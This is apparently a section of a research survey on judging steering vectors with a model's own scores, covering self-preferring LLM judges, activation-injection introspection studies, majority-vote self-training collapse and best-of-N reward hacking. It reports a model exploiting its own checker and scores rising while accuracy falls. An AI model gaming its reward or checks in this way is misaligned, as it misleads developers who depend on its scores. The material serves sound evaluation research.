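
In all three cases, the score rises from 6.0 to 7.0 when each version scores its own answers. With better answers, the whole increase comes from the answers. With a more generous judge, it comes from the steered judge giving every answer an extra point. With different taste, the original judge scores the steered answers half a point lower than the original answers. Compared with the original judge, the steered judge scores the steered answers 1.5 points higher and the original answers one point lower.

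Pairwise choices are less affected by a judge's generosity, because a judge that adds a point to both answers still picks the same one. If we convert the score differences to probabilities with the logistic function, both judges pick the steered answer 73% of the time in the case with better answers and 50% of the time in the case with a more generous judge. A change in the judge's taste still affects the result, with the unsteered judge picking the steered answer 38% of the time and the steered judge picking it 88%.

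The comparison shows whether steering changed the judge's standard, but not whether the original or the steered standard is closer to readers' own. A judge that normally overrates long answers might agree with readers more often after being steered toward brevity. And if the judges share a bias, worse answers can produce the same pattern as better ones.

### Vectors that change a verdict

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows directly that steering can move a judge's standard. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while it judged and left the answers unchanged. Llama and GPT-3.5 had each summarised 1,000 news articles, and Llama judged which summary of each article was better. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and dropped pairs where the order changed its verdict. A vote of three outside models, Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet,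 served as the correct choice.

The researchers tried to reduce self-preference by changing the verdicts in which Llama chose its own summary but the outside models preferred GPT-3.5's. They built vectors in two ways. The first was the usual averaging method, with unbiased verdicts as the desired behaviour. The second, optimisation, started from examples in which Llama strongly favoured its own worse summary, and adjusted a vector by gradient descent until Llama was likely to choose the other one. They built each kind once with prompts that labelled Llama's own summary and once with prompts that hid who wrote each summary.

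The table shows how many verdicts changed. For comparison, it includes a version of Llama that the researchers fine-tuned on the outside models' choices.

| Intervention | Llama wrongly chose its own summary | Llama rightly chose its own summary | Llama rightly chose GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
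| Optimised vector, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Three of the four vectors changed 97% of the biased verdicts, but they also overturned many correct ones. A vector that made Llama choose GPT-3.5's summary every time would score 100%, 100% and 0% across the table. The averaged vectors come fairly close to those scores, so they seem to have pushed Llama away from its own summaries whether or not those were better.

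If the three kinds of verdict were equally common, Llama's accuracy would start at 67%. The averaged vectors would lower it to 61% or 62%, the optimised vector with hidden authors would leave it at 67%, and fine-tuning would raise it to 77%. The actual effect depends on how common each kind of verdict is.

Steering may also have moved Llama further from human preference on the supposedly biased verdicts. In the human check, people agreed with the outside models on only 43.8% of these verdicts, compared with 84.7% of those where Llama had rightly chosen its own summary and 90.5% of those where it had rightly chosen GPT-3.5's. There were only two summaries to choose from, so people presumably sided with Llama's original verdict in more than half of the supposedly biased cases. Steering changed nearly all the verdicts in that group.

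These vectors were built to change verdicts, unlike a vector for brevity or warmth. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) give some idea of which directions matter. They had judges score answers from 1 to 10, then changed the presentation but not the content, for example by adding that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful. Where this clearly changed the score, they used the change in the judge's activations to estimate a direction for each kind of bias.

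Adding one of these directions at a single layer reproduced the biased scores on answers with no such note. Subtracting it brought the scores of biased inputs back toward their original level. Random vectors of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. The experiments used three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers claim only that the directions are enough to produce biased scores, and leave open whether biased scores normally arise this way.

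The weak effect of random pushes suggests that most directions would barely affect a judge. But the biases that Xu and colleagues studied include verbosity and tone, which developers also steer. A vector for longer or more scholarly answers might point partly along the direction that makes a judge reward them. Nobody can tell from this experiment how often that happens, because the researchers built their directions from a model reading answers, while developers usually use steering vectors to change how a model writes them.

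In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect some overlap. They traced which components of five open models affected ratings of grammar, similarity, sentiment and preference. The tasks shared many components in the middle and later layers, so a vector added in an earlier layer passes through them. In Gemma 3 12B, pushing one of these components along a single direction raised the rating of the same text from 3 to 4.

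Feldhus and colleagues also found that the requested answer format can change a verdict. Gemma rated two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. A developer comparing a steered judge with an unsteered one should therefore give both the same question in the same format.

### Can a model tell that it is being steered?

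A model that could detect the steering might be able to allow for it. Lindsey (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He made a steering vector for each of 50 random words by contrasting a prompt about that word with prompts about others. He then told the model that someone might inject a "thought" into its activations, injected one of the vectors, and asked whether it detected anything. To count as a success, the model had to say yes, name the concept, and report the injection before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own output.

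Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Later studies used open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. It also removed the direction associated with refusing requests, on the suspicion that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected vectors into an earlier part of a conversation and asked the model about them afterwards. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to detect injections and tested them on new concepts.

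| Model | Study | Injections reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | about 20%, with the concept named | 0 in 100 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with an explanatory document | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 39.9% | 0.8% |
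| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to detect injections | Fonseca Rivera and Africa | 95.5% | 0% |

The rates aren't directly comparable. For example, Lindsey required the model to identify the right concept, while the figures from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues are the average probability that the model gives to "yes". Still, they show how much the result depends on the set-up. The document in the table, which explains how a model could access its earlier activations, helped Qwen but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers under injection suggested that it had detected the concept.

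The ability to detect an injection also depends on training. The pretrained version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, real detection first appeared after training on preference pairs. A developer who used a purely pretrained model to avoid human judgements at every stage would probably lose even this unreliable signal.

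A model may also say "yes" without having detected anything. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected vectors into Llama 3.1 8B and at first seemed to find that the model detected them with 97.3% accuracy. But the same injections increased its tendency to say "yes" by almost exactly as much when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so the vectors had simply made "yes" more likely. Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no such increase.

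The same effect could distort rubric scoring, because steering may make the judge pass answers on more criteria without changing how it evaluates them. In Llama, the vectors made "yes" more likely when added at early layers and "no" slightly more likely at most later ones, so the error could raise or lower scores. A developer can check for it by adding questions whose answer is certainly "no", as Hahami and colleagues did.

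Llama's answers did carry some information about the injections. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked which one, the model identified the correct sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. A general bias toward answering "yes" can't explain either result. Both abilities disappeared when the vector was injected at later layers.

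Pearson-Vogel and colleagues switched the vector off before asking their question, and the text of the conversation was the same with and without the injection. The model's answer still changed because it reused intermediate results it had stored for the earlier text while the vector was on. If a developer has a model write a steered answer, switches off the steering and asks for a verdict in the same conversation, the judge may still be partly steered for the same reason. The developer can get an unsteered verdict by having the model process the text again from the beginning.

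### Noticing steering and judging the result

Suppose a model reported every use of a brevity vector and never gave a false alarm. Its reports would be the same whether readers liked the short answers or disliked them, because the reports would only cover how the answers were produced, and readers' preferences depend on the answers themselves.

Detection doesn't seem to protect a model from the effects of steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used vectors to push five models toward wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the intended wrong answer more often after being trained to detect injected vectors, and for Gemma 2 9B the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. One reason is that strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Training also lowered Gemma's MMLU score from 73.9% to 51.1%, which would probably make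 it a worse judge. The trained detector mostly missed vectors that pointed in unfamiliar directions, so it might not notice those from a new steering method.

Steering can also affect whether a model says it meant what it wrote. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" as the model's reply and then asked the model about it. Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident. When he also injected a vector for "bread" into the activations before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. A steering vector could lead a model to endorse an answer it would otherwise have rejected.

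Steered models sometimes correct their own output while still writing it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them toward something unrelated. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. Llama restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 responses. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials.

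McKenzie and colleagues tested what prompted the restarts by having an unsteered copy of Llama 70B continue the openings of steered answers that had gone off topic. The unsteered copy restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, depending on how much text it received, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In the matched comparison, the steered model restarted only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of its restarts helped. The off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a correction without any awareness of the steering, and steering made the model worse at correcting such text.

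This is the closest published experiment to a comparison of steered and unsteered judges on the same text. But it concerns obvious failures, and even the unsteered model let most of them pass. A restart also may not improve the text for the reader. McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model can't distinguish helpful from harmful steering, so it might also resist a change that readers want.

No published study appears to have compared steered and unsteered judges on both steered and unsteered answers, using a vector meant to make answers more preferable. Barzdukas and colleagues varied the judge but kept the answers fixed, and their vectors had no role in writing those answers. A more complete test would use the same vector, such as one for brevity or warmth, to steer both the writing and the judging. It should include a random vector of the same size, to show how much any disturbance changes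 the verdicts, and human choices on some of the same pairs. Apart from collecting those choices, the test would take little extra work, since anyone who has steered an open model already has both versions of the model and can generate both sets of answers.

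## How self-generated scores can reinforce a model's biases

A comparison of steered and unsteered judges covers only one round of steering. Methods such as SIMS run several rounds, each starting with answers from the model as steered so far. If the model supplies the score, a mistake in the first round can affect all later rounds, whether it comes from self-preference, a preference for long answers or a false belief. Most research on this loop concerns training rather than steering, and it uses problems with known answers, so researchers can see when the scores no longer reflect correctness.

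### Rewarding the most common answer

In a common version of the loop, the model answers the same question many times and treats its most common answer as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. Training raises the probability of rewarded answers but penalises large departures from the model's previous behaviour. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effects of this training.

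Let $\pi_k(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ after round $k$, and let $r(y)$ be its reward. The next round looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}$$

The second sum, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if nothing changes and grows as the probabilities move. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The best trade-off multiplies each probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If $p_k$ is the majority answer's share after round $k$, then

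$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\cdot\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same constant. Suppose that constant is $e$, about 2.72, and the model initially assigns 40% probability to one wrong answer, 30% to the correct answer, and the rest to other wrong answers.

| Round | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
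| Start | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| 2 | 83.1% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The model scores itself by the share of its answers that match its most common answer, so its score rises from 40% to 93% while its accuracy falls from 30% to 3.5%. If that answer had been correct, the score would have risen the same way and accuracy would have risen with it to 93%, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from the score alone.

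The table shows the fastest possible change. In practice, as He and colleagues point out, each round of training takes one small step and makes only part of that change. The growth also depends on measuring the penalty from the previous round's model. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the majority share would settle at 64.4%, because the constant would apply only once.

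He and colleagues present a theorem that the majority answer's share approaches 100% if that answer stays the same and its share rises in every round. As stated, these conditions aren't quite enough, since a share can keep rising and still level off below 100%. Full steps like those in the table would guarantee the result. The paper extends the analysis to other scores that a model computes from its own probabilities or its agreement with itself, and concludes that they all lead to sharpening, which concentrates probability on answers the model already favoured.

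### How performance rises and then falls

He and colleagues tested this on the pretrained model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training it on about 17,000 maths problems and testing it on separate competition problems. Early on, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as rewarding the correct one, and sometimes better. Later, the model's agreement with itself kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers varied four training settings, and performance eventually declined under nearly all of them. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

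They also compared five rewards that need no answer key, tuning the settings for each one separately.

| Reward | What it favours | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Answers that match the most common one | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Confident predictions, measured against a uniform guess | Slow decline |
| Probability | Answers with a high probability as a whole | Answers became too short |
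| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |

The probability reward favours short answers because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens scores about 0.35 and one of 100 tokens about 0.00003. A developer who used this score to evaluate a vector for brevity would conclude that it worked very well, even if readers disliked the answers. The entropy rewards take an average over the tokens instead, so padding the text with predictable words can raise the score.

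To see whether training corrected mistakes or only strengthened existing preferences, the researchers trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. Its most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

Training on a problem can still improve answers to other problems. He and colleagues picked six problems on which the reward mostly favoured wrong answers and trained the model on each separately. The model became more confident in those errors, yet it went from wrong to right on two problems it hadn't trained on. The researchers attribute this to the model's confidence being a better guide to correctness on the new problems.

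The number of problems also made a large difference. In runs of 600 steps, performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. One set of 32 consisted almost entirely of problems whose majority answer was wrong, yet training on it still improved results on the competition problems. He and colleagues suggest that a small set makes the model memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour much. After 600 steps, training on 32 problems had moved the model's probabilities about half as far from the original as training on 512 had.

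### Why wrong votes can cancel out

The table of rounds treats a question as if the model trained on it alone, but training usually adds up the changes from hundreds of questions and applies them to shared weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this can make training on majority votes nearly as effective as training on the answer key. In typical batches, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question comes from that question. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless wrong votes on other questions push the model in the same direction.

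A hundred vectors of length 1 have a sum of length 100 if they all point the same way, but only about 10 if they point in random directions. So if correct votes share a direction and wrong votes don't, the correct votes dominate the sum of a large enough batch, even when many votes are wrong.

Wilson and colleagues tested five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For the same set of answers, they compared the weight update that majority votes would produce with the one the answer key would produce. After correcting for the limited number of questions, the two updates pointed in the same direction on every model, within the margin of error. In one batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still favoured the correct answer on 82% of them.

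Another of their experiments, on the 1.7B model, separates the number of errors from their pattern. They reversed some of the correct rewards at random and others by a rule, applied to every question, that marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The figures give the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction and a negative number means the update points partly backward.

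| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors only made the update smaller, but errors that correlated with answer length ruined its direction at the same error rate. This matters for preferences because a judge's bias toward long answers, confident language or bullet points probably affects its verdicts in the same way on most prompts.

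The experiment doesn't show that training without labels works as well as training with them. Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base both ways and tested it on maths problems, taking the most common of 64 answers to each. After 20 steps, that answer was right on 77.2% of the problems when the model was trained on its own votes and 84.5% when it was trained with the answer key, up from 74.7% before training. The runs were also shorter than those of He and colleagues, who also found that the two kinds of reward did about equally well at first. Errors accumulated slightly faster than random ones would, so training could still collapse later.

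Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, use a reward that favours answers whose intermediate steps already point to the final result, with a bonus for exploring less likely reasoning. Llama 3.2 3B reached 51.2% on a set of maths problems with this reward, compared with 51.8% for training with an answer key. The researchers designed it partly because majority voting rewards a model for agreeing with itself, so a model can get a perfect score by answering "0" to every maths problem.

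Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for why a model might end up there, and why large training sets make it more likely. In his model, the preference between two answers to question $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ affects only question $i$, $v$ affects all the questions, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared effect. With $N$ questions, each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ receives a contribution from every question. While the model is still undecided, a small imbalance in $v$ pushes more questions toward the same answer, and their votes then push $v$ further in that direction. Once the model is confident enough in its answer to a question, that answer is harder for $v$ to change. With more questions, the model takes longer to become confident about each one, which gives the shared effect more time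 to dominate.

Ding tested the idea in simulations and on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained to compare sums of digits. With the shared direction removed, the network never collapsed, and putting the direction back made it collapse again. The theory was less accurate in predicting which networks would collapse, as more collapsed than predicted. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the explanation for the results of He and colleagues is plausible but unconfirmed.

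### When an answer locks in

Average accuracy can rise even when a model gets worse on many individual questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems while three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters trained on their own majority votes. Overall, the models got worse on 21.6% of the problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. On a set of 500 maths problems, Llama 3.2 3B's average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though it got worse on 53.8% of them. Most of the improvement came from problems it could already solve some of the time, which don't count as newly solved. Qwen3-4B started stronger and got worse on only 0.8%.

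Wilson and colleagues, who tested a model on problems it hadn't trained on, saw wrong majority answers corrected more often than correct ones were lost. Of 66 hard problems with a wrong majority answer, 13 had a correct one after 20 steps, while only 4.4% of those that started with a correct majority answer lost it. Lin and colleagues trained their model repeatedly on the test problems themselves, which may explain why their results differ. Wilson and colleagues name repeated use of the same questions as a case in which errors could build up.

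Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate as a warning sign that needs no labels. It is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, and it rises while several answers are competing and falls as one takes over. For Llama on the 500 problems, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high, and in only 3.3% after it fell. Problems that had got worse rarely recovered. They used the flip rate to weaken or skip risky updates, which reduced the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0% for Llama. However, the flip rate also falls when the model settles on a correct answer, so a drop doesn't indicate whether the answer is right.

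Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, predict the winner before training begins. They used multiple-choice questions with ten options and counted an answer as locked in once its probability reached 95%. In the sets of questions that they kept training for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and none of them later switched to another answer. The outcome was often settled much earlier, because luck in the first few votes can put either of two close answers ahead, and the reward then widens the lead. In the simplest case,

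$$P(\text{the second-placed answer wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $g$ is the first answer's initial lead, $\eta$ is the size of each training step, $\bar\sigma$ is the amount of noise in the votes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A smaller lead or a larger step gives the second answer a better chance. The worked example at the start leaves out this element of luck, since it assumes that every vote finds the true majority.

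In a real network, changing the probability of one option also affects the others through the shared weights. The simple formula did badly because of these side effects, so Hwang and colleagues measured them before training and included them in a simulation of the race. The simulation used no outcomes, but it predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to them. It covered three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers don't claim that its probabilities are exact. When 64 questions shared weights, the answer that started in the lead won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when each question was trained alone.

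The prediction is about which answer the model will settle on, not whether that answer is correct. On 113 of the 500 questions, the smaller Qwen model's leading answer was wrong and its second was right. Hwang and colleagues suggest using the predictions to find the questions the model has not yet settled, where a label could help most.

### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own scores if they contain information that its answers don't already use. *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Song and colleagues, measures this as the generation-verification gap. The model writes many answers, scores them and keeps the high-scoring ones. The gap is how much better the kept answers are than its ordinary ones. If the gap is zero or negative, the model gains nothing from training on the kept answers.

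A small calculation shows what the judge must be able to do. Suppose a model gives a correct answer with probability $p$. It writes two answers and keeps the one it judges to be better. One is right and the other wrong with probability $2p(1-p)$, and in those cases the model keeps the right one with probability $a$. Its accuracy becomes

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,a = p + p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

so selection helps if $a$ is above 0.5 and does harm if it is below. People often summarise the condition by saying that a model must judge better than it generates, but that can mislead. A model that is right 90% of the time improves to 93.6% with a judge that picks the right answer in only 70% of mixed pairs. The judge just has to be right more often than wrong where the answers differ.

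Majority voting fails this test when the majority answer to a question is wrong, because the judge ranks that answer higher the more often the model writes it. This is why accuracy falls in the worked example.

*Mind the Gap* reports results on school maths problems for several ways of asking for the verdict. The table gives the relative gap, in percent, for some of the Qwen1.5 models.

| Model size | Multiple-choice verdict | Reasoning, then yes or no | Reasoning, then a score |
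|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −1.62 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| 7B | 7.46 | 3.98 | 1.84 |
| 14B | −6.09 | 1.79 | 1.69 |
| 72B | 4.61 | 3.43 | 2.47 |

The 14B model's selected answers were worse when it chose them with multiple-choice verdicts and better when it reasoned before choosing. The gap therefore depends on both the model and how it is asked to judge, and a developer can't assume that a bigger model has a larger gap. Measuring the gap also required an answer key to determine whether the selected answers were better.

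The gap may be easiest to achieve when checking is simpler than solving. He et al. used a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination can take many attempts, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters improved much more when they checked their own solutions than with an entropy reward. The checks became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checker, but their accuracy then recovered. The pretrained 1.7B model improved with only one of two prompts for checking, while the version trained to follow instructions improved with both.

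Preferences can't be checked by calculation, as arithmetic can. A model may well be better at recognising an answer people like than at writing one, but it relies on the same learned assumptions about what people want for both. If those assumptions are wrong for a group of users, the model is likely to write the wrong kind of answer for them and then score that answer highly.

### Choosing the best of many answers

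Best-of-N sampling needs no training or repeated rounds, but it is also vulnerable to reward hacking. The harm depends on the kind of error in the score. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of the winning answer's lead over the average score then reflects true quality, and the rest is error. The score overstates the improvement, but sampling more answers still improves the winner's true quality on average.

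The outcome is different when the score is far too high for a few answers. Suppose the score is exactly right for 99% of answers, whose quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% have a quality of −1 but get a score of 5 because they have some feature that the judge overrates.

| Answers to choose from | Chance of picking a flawed one | Average score of the pick | Average true quality |
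|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| 256 | 92% | 4.8 | −0.7 |

As the judge selects from more answers, the score keeps rising, while true quality peaks and then falls below that of a single unselected answer. A spot check of the judge on ordinary answers would probably miss the problem, because the judge is right 99% of the time. But when it selects from 256 answers, nearly all the answers the user sees are flawed.

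The numbers are invented, but He and colleagues observed a similar pattern during training, where the reward kept rising after accuracy started to fall. The cases differ because training changes which answers the model writes, while best-of-N only chooses among them.

### What carries over to steering

He and colleagues excluded self-rewarding methods for general tasks, so their results don't directly cover preferences. Steering also changes far less than training does. A vector for a 7-billion-parameter model contains only a few thousand numbers, too few to store a separate answer for each of thousands of prompts. Preference tasks often have no most common answer to reward, because two good replies to a request for advice might have hardly a sentence in common, whereas correct solutions to a maths problem end in the same number.

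Some conclusions still hold because they follow from arithmetic. The calculation in the worked example doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is right. Any method that keeps what its own score favours will tend to raise that score, whether or not people like the result. This applies to search, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, as well as to training. If a model with the same starting probabilities answers 100 times and returns its most common answer, it will return the wrong one almost nine times out of ten, compared with four times out of ten if it answers once.

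The argument about errors that cancel also carries over, because the common recipe for a steering vector is an average of differences. Let $v^*$ be the average difference in activations between the answers people prefer and the ones they reject. If the model's ranking reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs at random, the expected vector is

$$\mathbb{E}[v] = (1-\varepsilon)\,v^* - \varepsilon\,v^* = (1-2\varepsilon)\,v^*$$

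With 30% of the pairs reversed, the vector points in the right direction but has 40% of its full length, and the developer can compensate by raising the steering strength. This helps explain how a fairly weak judge could produce a useful vector.

Averaging over many pairs doesn't remove a bias that the model's choices share. Suppose readers care about quality and not length, but the model picks the longer answer in 65% of pairs and the better answer in 70%. If length and quality correspond to separate directions of equal size, the steering vector consists of 0.4 units of quality and 0.3 units of length, so it points about 37 degrees away from the quality direction. Using more pairs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce this error, and raising the steering strength increases both quality and length. A test that uses the same model as the judge could favor the extra length as well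 as the extra quality.

Tuning can also cause over-selection. A developer who tries 12 layers at 10 strengths each has 120 versions to choose from, and picking the one with the highest self-assigned score favours versions that the judge happens to overrate. Strong steering makes unusual text more likely, and the judge may score such text less reliably. Fixing the layer and strength in advance would reduce the risk.

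The compounding in the worked example applies to SIMS only by analogy. In the example, bias compounds because each round starts from the probabilities that the last one produced. In SIMS, the steered model writes the new answers, but the procedure fits each round's steering to the original model's activations. An early bias can still return through the answers, since a model steered toward length gives the judge longer answers to choose from. But the bias need not grow by a constant factor, or at all. For example, if all the answers become equally long, the judge can no longer favor longer ones.

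Evidence on the size of the training set doesn't transfer directly either. A steering vector is added to every prompt, so it can't sharpen each answer separately, but it also has no parameters for individual prompts that could resist a common push. If Ding's explanation applied here, steering by a self-generated score could spread a single habit across all of a model's answers, even with a small set of prompts. This is speculation, since his experiments didn't involve steering or pretrained language models. A fixed limit on the vector's strength would also restrain the effect.

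Free-form answers rarely match word for word, so a steered model would be more likely to lock in a style than one particular answer. A developer could watch for this with something like the flip rate, by having the model rank the same pairs of answers after each round and counting how many rankings change. As with maths problems, a low count would show only that the rankings had become stable.

The most relevant evidence from steering itself is that SIMS's GPT-4o scores level off after three or four rounds. Zhu and colleagues suggest better ranking prompts for future work. The plateau could mean that the current ranking has run out of useful information, that the steering has reached its limit, or that later rounds change things GPT-4o's scores don't capture. It doesn't show how the model's own score changed. To look for the pattern that He and colleagues found, a researcher would have to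 record both scores after each round, using the original model for the self-generated score so that the standard stays fixed. If that score kept rising while the outside one stalled or fell, the loop would probably be reinforcing the model's biases. The outside score came from an answer key in the maths experiments, but for preferences it would have to come from people.

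## Checks that show an effect without showing a preference

Before paying people to compare answers, a developer can run several cheaper checks that need no preference labels. Each can expose a particular fault, such as a vector that does nothing, one that damages the text, or one that would have worked as well with meaningless training data. Zhu and colleagues tested SIMS for the last fault, and the result affects how to interpret the method's main scores.

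### Random labels as a placebo

When Zhu and colleagues sorted the answers into preferred and rejected sets at random, the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3 8B still rose from 2.86% to 6.03% with 500 samples, then levelled off. Random labels carry no information about quality, so this run serves as a control, measuring how much the win rate rises without preference information.

A gain over the unsteered model is therefore weak evidence that the preference signal caused it. The placebo is a fairer comparison. After three rounds, SIMS reached 20.06%, which is 17.2 points above the unsteered model and 14.0 above the placebo, so the ranking probably accounts for most of the gain. The placebo's share is larger with less data. In a separate experiment with 1,000 prompts, SIMS reached 11.02%. If random labels still reached 6.03%, they would account for nearly two fifths of that gain.

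The placebo's gain may not mean that the answers got better. With only 10 prompts, SIMS raised the length-controlled win rate from 2.86% to 4.18%, even though its plain win rate fell from 3.35% to 1.50%, meaning GPT-4o chose the steered answers less than half as often. The same could have happened with random labels, for which Zhu and colleagues discuss only the length-controlled rate. A placebo run would be more informative at the 2,048-token limit, where SIMS gained 5.7 points. A placebo gain of three points would be more than half of that effect, but the gain might also disappear.

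Random labels still produce a vector because chance differences don't cancel exactly. Let $d_i$ be the difference in activations between two answers to prompt $i$, and let $s_i$ be a coin flip, $+1$ or $-1$, that decides which answer counts as preferred. The averaging recipe gives $v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i d_i$. Over many shuffles its average is zero, but for any direction $u$ of length 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot v)^2\big] = \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u\cdot d_i)^2$$

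The right-hand side is largest for the directions in which the answers differ most. If a model's answers vary mainly in length, shuffled labels will tend to give a vector for either longer or shorter answers, at random. SIMS uses a different fitting procedure, so the formula is only a rough guide to what happened there.

Shuffled labels are a stricter control than a vector of random numbers. Llama-3 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction. A random vector would therefore barely affect response length, and it tests only the effect of adding a vector of that size. Either control vector should have the same norm as the real one. Shuffling reduces the norm of the averaged vector, so without rescaling, the shuffled control would steer the model more weakly.

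The placebo also needs as many attempts as the real method. If placebo scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 120 averages about 2.6. A developer who tries 120 combinations of layer and strength for the real vector should therefore try 120 for the placebo.

Another SIMS run may show how much selection matters. Zhu and colleagues collected "10 random samples" and kept the one with the highest length-controlled rate. The run scored 6.26% with 500 samples and 11.69% with 2,000, close to the 11.89% that SIMS reached after one round. Their description could mean ten random labellings or ten answers. If they drew labellings, picking the best by its test score nearly matched a round of real rankings. If they drew answers, the selection used GPT-4o's preferences, so the run wasn't a placebo.

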